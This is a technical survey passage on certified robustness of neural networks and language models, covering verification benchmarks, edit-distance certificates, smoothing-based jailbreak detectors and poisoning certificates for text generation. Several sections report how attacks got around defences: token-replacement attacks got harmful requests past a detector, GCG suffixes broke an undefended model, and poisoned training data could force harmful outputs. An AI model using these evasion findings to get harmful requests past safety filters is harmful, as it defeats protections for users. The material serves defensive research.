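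Both groups tested small transformers on SST and Yelp, two datasets for judging whether a text is positive or negative. The table gives average certified l2 radii for a change to one word's embedding vector. Each group trained its own models, so only the last two columns of each row are comparable.

| Method | Dataset | Layers | Hidden size | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
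| GaLileo | SST | 3 | 128 | 0.328 | 0.337 |
| GaLileo | SST | 12 | 128 | 0.0037 | 0.0047 |
| GaLileo | Yelp | 3 | 256 | 0.125 | 0.148 |
| Mixed product bounds | SST | 3 | 256 | 0.271 | 0.279 |
| Mixed product bounds | Yelp | 3 | 256 | 0.130 | 0.142 |

The largest improvement over CROWN-BaF in the GaLileo results is a factor of 2.91, for l1 changes to a six-layer model, although the abstract gives 3.24. Depth affects the radius far more than the choice of method does, since the radius on SST is about 70 times smaller with 12 layers than with three. The radius also shrinks when several words can change at once, averaging 0.047 for the three-layer SST model when five of the most sensitive words change. Even these radii are for simplified models, whose normalisation layers leave out the usual division by the standard deviation.

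Huang and colleagues' mixed bounds raised the average radius by between 0.3% and 10%, depending on the model and the distance. For a three-layer model, one check took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for the earlier method, and finding each radius required about 15 checks. Their models had two classes, so each check involved a single margin.

### Certifying a weaker claim

With many classes, it may be enough to prove that the correct class stays among the k highest, or that the answer stays within a group of acceptable classes. Both claims follow from the radii for individual rivals. Let r_j be a distance within which rival j provably can't overtake the predicted class y. The prediction can't change within the smallest r_j. For y to drop out of the top k, at least k rivals must overtake it, so y stays in the top k up to the k-th smallest r_j. If a group contains y, the answer stays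 within the group up to the smallest r_j among the classes outside it.

In the three-class linear example with input (2, 0), class C can overtake A at a distance of 1.2 and B can do so at 2.0. The label is therefore safe up to 1.2, but A stays in the top two up to 2.0. If A and C form a group, the label also stays in that group up to 2.0. Both 2.0 radii are exact because all three classes tie at (0, 0), and just beyond it A comes last at some inputs and B comes first at others.

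The same rule works for randomized smoothing, where the k-th smallest radius belongs to the k-th strongest rival by vote share. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the top class has 40% of the votes, the runner-up 30% and every other class at most 5%. The label is guaranteed not to change within a radius of 0.068, and the top class is guaranteed to stay in the top two within a radius of 0.348. When the vote shares are estimated from a sample, the upper bounds for the k strongest rivals must all hold at once, so each bound gets 1/k of the error allowance set aside for rivals.

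Certifying only that a class stays in the top k can also remove the need for a majority. If a class has a share p of the votes, its k-th strongest rival can have at most (1 − p)/k, because the rivals share the remaining votes. The class therefore has a positive top-k radius whenever p is above 1/(k + 1). With 20% of the votes and σ = 0.5, a token is certain to stay in the top ten up to a distance of 0.141, however the other tokens divide the rest. Merging all rivals into one class gives no radius for this token.

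The label itself may change within the larger radius, however. If software always picks the most probable token, a top-ten guarantee doesn't determine which token it will pick. A group certificate is useful only if a mistake within the group is harmless. Grouping cat breeds may suit an app that sorts pet photos, but grouping speed-limit signs would hide the dangerous error of reading one limit as another.

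*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for deterministic verification of an object detector that proposes 845 boxes for each image. A verifier has to prove only that at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, proved this in 66 of 72 cases. This doesn't rule out other boxes reporting objects that aren't there.

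### The largest networks verified by late 2026

In the July 2026 competition, success depended strongly on the type of network. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on four image benchmarks.

| Network | Classes | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1,000 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet ResNet | 200 | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
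| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, has 1,000 classes, so neither size nor the number of rivals makes verification impossible. But its 18 cases ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image, and a proof for one pixel covers far fewer attacks than a proof for the whole image. The benchmark's transformers were about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, yet more than a third of their cases remained unresolved at an l-infinity radius of one brightness step. The transformer benchmark leaves out cases that a simpler linear method could easily prove, so the success rate of 123 out of 200 understates success on ordinary images.

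Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. This benchmark is a poor test of soundness because its designers had also removed every image for which their attack found an adversarial example, so even an unsound verifier that approved every case would probably lose no points. On two other benchmarks, Ladner and colleagues penalised ACT for a total of ten answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

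Some work outside the competition targets language models. Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 method by Duong, Le and Nguyen that aims to verify large GPT models, so VGG-16 may not be the largest network anyone has verified. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies region-based checks to the attention inside two language models, BERT-tiny and GPT-2. It certifies which token gets the most attention by comparing the attention scores directly, so it doesn't need to bound the softmax that follows. The products that give these scores can be tracked exactly in BERT-tiny, but GPT-2 normalises the values first, so its bounds need an extra term.

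## What is a certified radius when the input is text?

A text certificate covers either up to a certain number of edits or, in the case of transformer verifiers, small shifts of the token vectors in embedding space. A user can't produce these small shifts by typing, but a large enough embedding radius could cover some real edits.

### Small shifts and real edits

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) compared shifts and edits for a small classifier that flags toxic comments. The classifier is a linear state-space model, which reads one token vector at a time and multiplies its internal state by a fixed matrix at each step. Because every step is linear, Thapliyal could calculate the exact range of outputs when every coordinate of every token vector moves by up to a chosen radius. Training penalized matrices that amplify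 earlier changes, so the range stopped widening as the comment got longer.

To relate these radii to text, Thapliyal measured the l-infinity distance between the vectors of words and their typos (the word with a character dropped), between pairs of synonyms, and between pairs of antonyms. The table gives the share of correctly classified comments that the method certified.

| Radius | Text change of similar size | Certified with the penalty | Certified without it |
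|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | well below an average typo | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.001 | the closest synonyms | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | – | 12.7% | 0% |

The radius reaches the main range of synonym distances only at about 0.005, where the method certifies few comments. Antonyms cause a different problem, because a ball in embedding space is defined by distance, not meaning. If a word's antonym is as close as its synonyms, any radius that covers the synonyms also requires the label to stay the same when the antonym replaces the word. Thapliyal describes the comparison as a rough guide, not a guarantee against edits.

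The ball also has the wrong shape for text edits. It allows every token to move slightly, while a substitution moves one token a long way and leaves the others unchanged. An insertion shifts every later token by one position, so nearly everything after it counts as changed when the texts are compared position by position.

A second experiment shows that a detector can resist shifts in its embeddings and still be easy to evade by replacing tokens. Thapliyal trained a larger, uncertified detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model produce content it should refuse. An attack that shifted the embeddings by up to 0.5 in l2 distance lowered the average score of 20 harmful prompts only from 3.681 to 3.675, and none of them escaped detection. Within ten steps, a token-replacement attack that used only the detector's scores got 28 of 30 direct requests past it, and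 one that also used gradients got all 30 past it.

### Counting edits

A substitution radius of r means that replacing up to r tokens can't change the label. The distance is the number of positions that differ, so both texts must have the same length. A Levenshtein radius of r means that no combination of up to r insertions, deletions and substitutions can change the label. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED* that inserting a single word takes a text outside every substitution certificate.

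The unit used to count edits also matters. Turning "good" into "bad" is one word edit but three character edits, so a radius of two characters doesn't cover it. Chen, Wei and colleagues note in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) that one extra space can change how a language model splits a text into tokens, so a radius of one token may not cover an edit of one character.

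Other certificates cover attacks that can change every word at once, but only to synonyms on a fixed list. For a 20-word text with eight synonyms per word, that allows about 12 quintillion texts. A substitution radius of 1 with a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows only about a million, but the replacement can be any word in the vocabulary, so neither guarantee implies the other.

### Hiding most of the text

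The text counterpart of Gaussian smoothing hides most tokens at random, classifies the rest, and takes a vote over many such samples.

Suppose the text has N tokens and each sample keeps k of them, chosen at random, with a mask in place of the rest. An attacker replaces r tokens. The chance that a sample keeps none of those r tokens is

q = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Now use the same random choice of positions for the original text and the altered one. With probability q, the two masked texts are identical, so the base classifier must give them the same label. The votes can differ only in the remaining share, 1 − q. The top class can lose at most that much and a rival can gain at most that much, so the label is safe if

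top share − runner-up's share > 2(1 − q)

The argument works for any base classifier and any number of classes, and the runner-up is the only other class that needs checking. For a text of 20 tokens with two kept in each sample, the requirement is as follows.

| Tokens replaced | Chance that none is visible (q) | Gap needed between the top two shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.805 | 0.389 |
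| 3 | 0.716 | 0.568 |
| 4 | 0.632 | 0.737 |
| 5 | 0.553 | 0.895 |
| 6 | 0.479 | 1.042 |

If the top class has 45% of the votes and the runner-up has 5%, the gap is 0.40 and the certified radius is two tokens. A vote of 70% to 30% has the same gap and the same radius, so the top class doesn't need a majority. No vote can certify six replacements here, because the gap can't exceed 1.

The threshold can't be lowered without more information. Suppose a text has ten tokens, each sample keeps one, and the base classifier assigns five tokens to class A, three to B and two to C. The gap is 0.2, exactly the threshold for one replacement. Replacing one A token with a B token produces a 4–4 tie.

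For a single replacement, q is 1 − k/N, so the gap must exceed 2k/N. A method that keeps half the tokens or more would need a gap above 1, so it can't certify even one replacement. Votes spread across many classes are also hard to certify, because the rule depends on the difference between the top two shares, not their ratio. If the top class has 1% of the votes and the runner-up has 0.1%, the gap is 0.009, and certifying one replacement requires a text of at least 223 tokens even if each sample shows only one of them. Gaussian smoothing handles the same shares much better because its radius shrinks far more slowly as votes spread.

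### A threshold that is too low by one

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a language model that either refuses a request or complies. Its method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, always keeps the system prompt and formatting, and samples k of the user's N tokens. It hides the other tokens by blocking the model's attention to them, which leaves the visible tokens in their original positions. Because ordinary models do badly on text with large gaps, Cheng and colleagues also fine-tune the model on partly hidden prompts.

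Their proof uses the overlap argument to derive the threshold 2(1 − q), or 2 − 2q. They then write that inserting the value of q gives the inequality in their theorem, but the theorem has 1 − 2q on the right-hand side, so the printed threshold is too low by 1. The same error appears in the main text and in the algorithm that computes the radius.

A three-token example shows that the printed version is wrong. Suppose the text is "a a b", each sample keeps one token, and each token votes for its own class. Class a has two thirds of the votes and class b has one third, so the gap is 1/3. For one replacement, q is 2/3 and the printed threshold is 1 − 4/3 = −1/3. The gap exceeds this threshold, so the algorithm certifies a radius of 1. But replacing one "a" with "b" gives class b two thirds of the votes. The correct threshold is 2/3, which is larger than the gap, so the radius should not be certified.

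When q is at least one half, the printed threshold is zero or negative, so any lead passes. The next table compares the median radii that Cheng and colleagues report for Llama-3-8B with the largest radius their proof allows, even for a unanimous vote. The last column gives the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

| User tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest valid radius | MMLU accuracy |
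|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70% of the tokens. Their main comparison uses prompts attacked with GCG, a method that searches for tokens to append to a harmful request. They report an average radius of 14.6 tokens when keeping 70% of the tokens and 18.4 when keeping half, but the valid radius is zero in both cases. Getting a useful valid radius requires hiding so much of the prompt that the model loses much of its accuracy.

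The reported radii don't follow from the printed formula either. With 100,000 samples and an error probability of 0.1%, a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of about 99.993% on the winning class's probability. With that bound, even the threshold 1 − 2q allows a radius of at most 7 when 70% of the tokens are kept and 13 when half are kept.

The attack results don't depend on the formula. GCG succeeded 84.2% of the time against the undefended model and 1.2% of the time against the version that keeps 70% of the tokens. This is evidence of resistance to GCG, but not a certificate. Cheng and colleagues include insertions and deletions in their definition of the threat, but their proof covers only replacements, so it doesn't apply to a GCG suffix, which is a series of insertions.

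### Filling the gaps with synonyms

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, try to make the votes more consistent. They first ask a language model to pick out the most important words and discard the others. They then mask some of the remaining words, fill the gaps with synonyms, and group the resulting sentences by meaning. Only the largest group votes. The certified radius is the largest number of replacements for which

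top share − runner-up's share > 2γ(1 − q)

The factor γ is meant to be an upper bound on how often a visible change alters the base classifier's answer. Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary overlap rule. A smaller γ gives a larger radius, but requires a proof that the bound holds. Wang and colleagues instead set γ to the top class's share, assuming that the classifier's answer is roughly independent of whether the sample contains a changed word.

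That assumption can fail. In the ten-token text with one token kept, suppose four tokens vote for A, three for B and three for C. With γ = 0.4, the gap of 0.1 exceeds the threshold for one replacement, 2 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the formula certifies a radius of 1. But replacing one A token with a B token makes B win by four votes to three. The error is most likely to matter when votes are spread out, because a low top share also lowers the threshold.

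Other steps weaken the guarantee further:

- The overlap argument requires hidden words to leave no trace. A synonym depends on the word it replaces, so changing a hidden word can change the sentence that the classifier sees.
- Wang and colleagues compute the shares from the largest group only. As with the filters that Khilji and colleagues studied, a small change to the input can alter which samples survive, and the proof doesn't limit the shares among survivors.
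- They count the radius on the shortened text. One edit to the full text could change which words the language model keeps, and so count as several edits after shortening.

The reported radii are therefore estimates. RanMASK, an earlier method, masks words and leaves the gaps unfilled, while SelfDenoise fills them with a language model. Both used the same shortened texts. Wang and colleagues obtained the following averages with GPT-3.5 as the base model, using 2,000 examples per dataset and 1,000 samples per example.

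| Dataset | Possible answers | RanMASK | SelfDenoise | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | 2 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| AG News, news topics | 4 | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.51 |
| GSM8K, maths problems | any number | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

The maths result is unusual because the answers don't come from a fixed list. The overlap rule still works, since it compares only the two most frequent answers. CluCERT also did better than the other two methods against two standard attacks. On AG News, for example, the TextBugger attack succeeded 29.8% of the time against CluCERT, compared with 34.4% against SelfDenoise and 47.1% against RanMASK.

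### Deleting words to certify insertions

Masking keeps every word in its place, so the overlap argument doesn't apply directly when an attacker inserts a word and moves the others. CERT-ED instead deletes each word independently with a fixed probability, the deletion rate, and closes up the remaining words. If the inserted word is deleted, the result could also have come from the original text.

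For r replacements, the chance that all the altered words disappear is

q = (deletion rate)^r

and the required gap is again 2(1 − q). Huang, Marchant and colleagues prove that this condition also covers any mixture of r insertions, deletions and replacements, so it gives a Levenshtein radius. An earlier version of the method handled only two classes and was tested on malware. The new proof bounds the top class and the runner-up separately, which extends it to any number of classes and removes the need for a majority.

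Replacements are the worst case, and a restricted attacker allows a larger radius. Suppose the attacker can only insert words. With probability q all the new words disappear, and the votes are distributed as before. The top class therefore keeps at least q times its old share, while the runner-up has at most q times its old share plus 1 − q. The label is safe if q × gap > 1 − q. A similar argument for an attacker who can only delete words requires a gap above 1 − q. With a deletion rate of 90% and a gap of 0.4, the certified radii are:

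| Allowed changes to the certified text | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Any edits | 2 |
| Insertions only | 3 |
| Deletions only | 4 |

Huang, Marchant and colleagues tested the method with RoBERTa, a language model that they fine-tuned on texts with words deleted. They estimated each text's radius from 4,000 samples, with 95% confidence. The last column below shows the largest radius that each deletion rate allows, given that q must be above one half.

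| Dataset | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 93.33% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB, film reviews | 231 | 90% | 88.26% | 2 | 6 |
| SpamAssassin, email | 228 | 90% | 97.81% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 270 | 90% | 98.28% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews, satirical news | 385 | 95% | 92.07% | 8 | 13 |

AG News has four classes, while IMDB and SpamAssassin have two. On SpamAssassin and LUN, at least half the texts reached the largest possible radius. Combined with the accuracy figures, this implies a certified accuracy of at least 47% at six word edits on both datasets. The radii on IMDB could be smaller because the sentiment of a film review may depend on a single "not", whereas a tenth of an email's words is usually enough to tell whether it is spam.

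CERT-ED had higher accuracy than RanMASK and certified a larger set of texts on every dataset except AG News, where its accuracy was slightly lower. On SatNews, it certified sets up to ten billion times larger at the same certified accuracy, partly because a Levenshtein radius includes texts of different lengths. It was also about three times as fast, because the model processes only the words that remain.

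CERT-ED's resistance to actual attacks was more mixed. On AG News, the TextFooler attack, which replaces words with synonyms, left CERT-ED with 56.1% accuracy and RanMASK with 48.5%. The Clare attack, which can also insert words, left CERT-ED with 67.9% and RanMASK with 77.3%, even though only CERT-ED certifies insertions. CERT-ED runs faster, so the attack could make about twice as many attempts against it in the time allowed.

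### Noisy texts as items in a knapsack

The overlap argument works well when noise hides words. If noise instead replaces words with random ones, an altered token can also appear by chance, so the calculation needs more care. Chen and colleagues treat it as a knapsack problem, which involves choosing among items with different weights and values.

Each possible noisy text is an item whose weight is the probability that noise produces it from the original input, and whose value is the probability that noise produces it from the altered input. Suppose we know only that a detector flags a share p of the noisy copies of the original. In the worst case, the flagged texts have a total weight of p and the smallest possible total value, which is the detector's score on the altered input. To find this minimum, Chen and colleagues sort the texts by value divided by weight and add them from the lowest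 ratio upwards until the weight reaches p, taking only a fraction of the last item if necessary.

Masking gives only two kinds of item. Let β be the chance of masking each token, and let the attacker replace d tokens. If at least one original token is still visible at a changed position, the noisy text can't have come from the altered input, so its value is zero. These items have a total weight of 1 − β^d. In the other texts all the changed positions are masked, and value equals weight. The worst case uses the worthless items first, which leaves

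score on the altered input ≥ p − (1 − β^d)

This is the overlap argument with q = β^d. To certify a label, we can apply the same calculation to the votes for the top class and to all the votes that the runner-up did not get. The second calculation limits how many votes the runner-up can gain.

With random replacement, each token changes with probability β to one of the other V − 1 tokens in the vocabulary, all equally likely. A text that still shows the original token now has a small positive value, because the noise could have restored that token. For one changed token, the guaranteed score is β/(V − 1) higher than under masking, as long as p is at most 1 − β/(V − 1).

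| Noise, with β = 0.5 and p = 0.8 | Guaranteed score after one replacement |
|---|---|
| Masking | 0.30000 |
| Random replacement, 5 tokens in the vocabulary | 0.42500 |
| Random replacement, 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary | 0.30001 |

Chen and colleagues prove that random replacement never gives a smaller radius than masking for the same detection share, provided β is at most 1 − 1/V. They also prove that its advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows, and almost none is left at the size of a language model's vocabulary.

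### Radii of 2.02 and 6.41 tokens

Chen and colleagues used these certificates for safety detectors, which they built by instructing language models to recognise harmful requests. There are only two outcomes, and the system flags a prompt if its average score over the noisy copies is at least 0.000046. They tested 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset, with a million noisy copies of each and a 99% confidence level per request. With β = 0.1, the average substitution radii were:

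| Detector | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

Random replacement did worse than masking for two of the detectors, which doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem compares the methods at the same detection share, but a detector may flag a harmful request less often when random words replace some of its tokens than when masks do.

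The average radius of 6.41 tokens comes from a different setting, designed for attacks that append a suffix. Chen and colleagues left the first ten tokens of each prompt unchanged, added 20 copies of a padding string at the end, and applied noise to everything after the first ten tokens. The 6.41 figure is for Llama-3-8B with random replacement and β = 0.25, and masking gave 6.57. The radius counts replacements among the tokens exposed to noise, including the padding, so it doesn't certify robustness to an attacker who appends any six tokens to the original prompt.

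Both results depend heavily on the very low threshold. Under masking, the score after d replacements is at most β^d in the worst case, even if the detector flags every copy of the original. With β = 0.1, this is 0.0001 for four replacements and 0.00001 for five, so no request can have a radius above 4. With β = 0.25, the limit is 7. If the system required the detector to flag a majority of copies, the radius would be zero in both settings. When Chen and colleagues tested the whole-prompt version, raising the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 also reduced the average radius to zero.

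At a threshold of 0.000046, an altered prompt could remain certified even if only about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies is flagged. If a system ran a few hundred copies, probably none would be flagged. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts, but they note that this doesn't independently estimate how often the detector would wrongly flag ordinary users.

The number of copies also limits the certified radius. In six representative settings, cutting the number from a million to 10,000 reduced the average radius for masking from 1.64 to 1.39. Longer prompts had larger radii. With random replacement at β = 0.25, repeating each request five times raised the Llama-3-8B average from 1.06 to 6.62, close to the limit of 7. Because this also repeats the harmful words, these prompts may be easier to certify than ordinary long prompts.

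### Bounding the effect of each character

LipsLev, the method in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025), computes an edit radius without sampling. It bounds how much one character edit can change each margin of a convolutional network, then divides the margin by that bound, as the Lipschitz certificates for images do.

Interval methods work poorly for this task. If an attacker can replace any character at any position, the interval for each position has to cover the embeddings of the whole alphabet, so together the intervals cover every text of the same length. Interval methods also can't represent insertions and deletions, which change the number of positions. One earlier method avoids the first problem by running part of the network on every text that is one replacement away, which can take tens of thousands of runs.

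LipsLev needs a distance between sequences of vectors, because the network turns each character into a vector. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the ERP distance, which aligns two sequences as Levenshtein distance does. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its norm to the total, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them. After an insertion, the later vectors can still be matched with their old counterparts without adding to the total.

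For a predicted class y and a rival j, they multiply three quantities:

- the largest change that one character edit can make to the embedding sequence;
- the largest factor by which each convolutional layer can stretch such a change;
- the size of the difference between the final weight vectors of y and j.

The product, G_j, limits how much the margin over j can change per edit. The certified radius is the smallest ratio of the margin over j to G_j across all rivals j, rounded down to a whole number of edits.

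The bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants, so an ordinary network would have radii of zero. LipsLev therefore divides each layer's output by that layer's constant during training, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) also describes. The trained network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 with respect to character edits, and one forward pass gives both the label and the radius.

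LipsLev reached a certified accuracy of 38.80% at one character edit and 13.93% at two on the four-class AG News dataset. It was four to seven orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods across the datasets tested, and its certificates have no sampling error. The radii are small compared with CERT-ED's median of two word edits on AG News, since replacing one word can take many character edits. LipsLev also uses a small convolutional network, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues haven't extended the proof to transformers.

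### Adding curvature to synonym certificates

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, use slope and curvature to limit the effect of synonyms. They allow every word to change to one of its eight nearest neighbours in embedding space, within a distance of 0.5. If δ_j is the change in input coordinate j, they bound the change in an output by

sum of M_j × |δ_j| + ½ × sum of T_jk × |δ_j| × |δ_k|

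The first sum runs over all coordinates and the second over all pairs. M_j limits the slope in coordinate j, and T_jk limits how quickly that slope changes as coordinate k moves.

The first sum is a valid bound by itself because M_j limits the slope at every input. The second sum, the curvature term, only makes the bound looser. Quadratic certificates for images need a curvature term because they start from the slope at the original input. With a slope limit of 3, a curvature limit of 4 and a move of 0.5, the first sum allows a change of 1.5, while the two sums together allow 2.0.

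The curvature term may still be useful as a training penalty, because it encourages a smoother network. Bouri and colleagues add both sums of limits to the training loss of a convolutional network and an LSTM, which reads a text word by word. For the LSTM, they compute limits only for the last step in each reading direction, so the limits don't bound the effect of a change that passes through earlier steps.

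The S-GBT paper's best result, 90.7% on the ten classes of Yahoo! Answers, is the accuracy under an attack called PSO, measured only on 1,000 texts that the network had classified correctly before the attack. The paper calls this certified robust accuracy, but withstanding one attack does not certify robustness. The table compares S-GBT with GBM, an earlier method that penalises only the slope, for the convolutional network under the same attack. Multiplying the first two percentages gives a rough estimate of accuracy under attack on all texts.

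| Dataset | Classes | Method | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Accuracy under attack, correct texts only | Estimate for all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2 | GBM | 90.2% | 84.3% | 76.0% |
| IMDB | 2 | S-GBT | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 10 | GBM | 72.8% | 67.3% | 49.0% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 10 | S-GBT | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |

On Yahoo! Answers, the estimated gain is about 8 percentage points, not the reported 23.4. On IMDB, the convolutional network does slightly worse overall with the curvature penalty because it misclassifies more reviews before any attack. The LSTM loses only 1.2 points of accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews and keeps most of its gain under attack. The penalty can improve resistance to synonym attacks, but Bouri and colleagues report no certified accuracy for either dataset.

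## What can be certified about a model that generates text?

A model that writes a reply chooses each token from its whole vocabulary, and each choice becomes part of the input for the next. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) uses the example of a 50,000-token vocabulary and a 100-token reply. That allows 50,000^100 possible answers, or about 10^470. Treating every complete answer as its own class would make smoothing useless, because noisy copies of one input rarely produce exactly the same text, and the votes would be split among answers that differ by a word. Researchers therefore certify either the tokens one at a time or a broader property of the answer, such as whether it is harmful.

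### Certifying every token

Suppose the software always picks the most probable token. A certificate for the fifth token assumes that the first four stay the same, since the model reads them before it chooses the fifth. Ghitu and Wicker point out that this certificate is unsound by itself, because an attacker who changes the second token also changes the input for the fifth. But the certificates can be chained. Within the first token's radius, the first token stays the same, so the certificate for the second token applies, and so on to the end:

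radius of the answer = minimum over all steps of the radius of that step's token, given the original tokens before it

A reply's certified radius is the smallest radius among its tokens, so one close vote can make it tiny. For a model that also reads an image, with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 added to the image, a token that wins by 99% of the votes to 1% has a radius of 1.16. If one vote in the reply is split 40% to 38% between two synonyms, the radius of that token, and therefore of the whole reply, is 0.013. Certifying a 100-token reply with 10,000 noisy copies per token also takes a million runs of the model, and the allowed sampling error has to be split across all 100 steps.

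The uncertain step may not matter. In one of Ghitu and Wicker's examples, a reply about cleaning a surface can begin with "You" or "To" without becoming more or less dangerous. In another, changing 2.3 grams of a chemical to 2.2 grams alters the procedure. A token certificate treats both changes alike. Prompts have the same problem. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a paraphrase can be many edits away from the original and still mean the same thing.

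Ghitu and Wicker therefore also certify that an attacker can't force a particular harmful token. Their attacker changes the training data, not the prompt. They split the training set into parts and train a separate model on each, so one poisoned example can corrupt only one model. The models vote on every token. Suppose 20 models cast ten votes for token A, six for B, four for C and none for a harmful token. An attacker who corrupts three models can change the winner from A to B, but would have to corrupt at least six to make the harmful token win.

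In tests with 20 models and one poisoned example, the basic voting rule certified an average of about six tokens of a reply against any change, while a specific harmful reply could be ruled out for 20 to 25 tokens. In a larger test, 500 models voted on which software tool an agent should call. For the median prompt, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 training examples to force a different valid call. None of these figures gives a radius for changes to the prompt.

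### When the software draws tokens at random

Many systems draw each token at random from the model's distribution, so one prompt can produce different answers. A certificate for the most probable token doesn't cover the others that could be drawn. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) instead considers the total probability that a reply of a given length is harmful. If this is 1%, a single test has a 99% chance of showing a safe reply, but someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

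In principle, a limit on KL divergence can certify this probability. Suppose a changed prompt shifts every next-token distribution by a KL divergence of at most c, whatever tokens came before. Over L tokens, the divergences add up to at most L × c, so by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any set of answers changes by at most √(L × c/2). With c = 0.0001 and 100 tokens, this is about 7 percentage points, so a 1% chance of harm could rise to 8%. The argument needs no majority and covers the whole vocabulary. However, c must hold after every possible beginning of a reply, and proving that would require a slope bound that current language models lack.

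### Judging the answer

Most certificates for generated text do not guarantee its exact wording. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues use a second model, the judge, to sort each answer into one of a few classes, such as "harmful" and "harmless" or the fixed commands of a robot. They keep the text prompt unchanged, add Gaussian noise to the accompanying image, and count how many of the resulting answers fall into each class. The generator and the judge together form an ordinary image classifier, so the usual radius, σ × Φ⁻¹(share of answers in the majority class), applies regardless of vocabulary size.

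As with any smoothing certificate, the radius applies only to the majority verdict, although Seferis and colleagues also describe it as a lower bound for the original model. A majority is also a weak standard for safety, because almost half of the noisy copies could produce harmful answers at the edge of the radius. The harmless share is guaranteed to stay above a stricter threshold τ only within a smaller radius of σ × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). If 99.9% of the answers are harmless (p = 0.999) and σ = 0.5, a harmless majority is guaranteed up to a radius of 1.55, but a harmless share of 99% is guaranteed only up to 0.38.

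They tested the method on LLaVA 1.6, a model that reads images and text, with Gemma 2 as the judge. The prompts were harmful requests from earlier work in which altered images had made such models comply. With σ = 0.5 and an allowed error of 0.1%, the number of noisy copies limits the radius as follows, even if the vote is unanimous.

| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius | Measured time on four A100 graphics cards |
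|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 2.8 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 38 seconds |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | – |

In measurements by Seferis and colleagues, 100 copies gave on average about 60% of the radius from 1,000 copies and half of the radius from 10,000, close to the ratios in the table. Certified accuracy fell less, by about 15% compared with 10,000 copies. Their approximate rule is that n copies give a fraction 1 − 1.64z/√n of the ideal radius, where z is 3.29 at this error level. The rule holds as long as most inputs have a majority share above 70%. One of the four prompts they plot got no certificate because the model mostly complied with it.

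These radii are small for an attack that can alter every pixel. In a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, a radius of 0.75 allows only about half a brightness step per value. The experiments also don't cover changes to the prompt's wording.

Seferis and colleagues extend the method to free-form answers by having the judge group those with the same meaning. Their procedure compares each answer with earlier ones, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers. But the smoothing proof requires a fixed rule that assigns each noisy copy to a class. One way to get such a rule is to choose a reference answer from a first batch and have the judge decide only whether each answer in a fresh batch means the same as the reference.

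### When the judge makes mistakes

No assumption about the judge's accuracy is needed to certify that its majority verdict will stay the same. To certify that the answers really are harmless, we also have to account for its errors. Let p be the true share of harmless answers, q the share that the judge calls harmless, and e the judge's error rate. An answer counts towards q if it is harmless and the judge is right, or if it is harmful and the judge is wrong:

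q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, so p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e)

With q = 80% and e = 10%, p is 87.5%, which raises the radius at σ = 0.5 from 0.42 to 0.58. Seferis and colleagues also prove that p is at least q whenever q is above one half and e is below one half, so a user who doesn't know e can leave out the correction.

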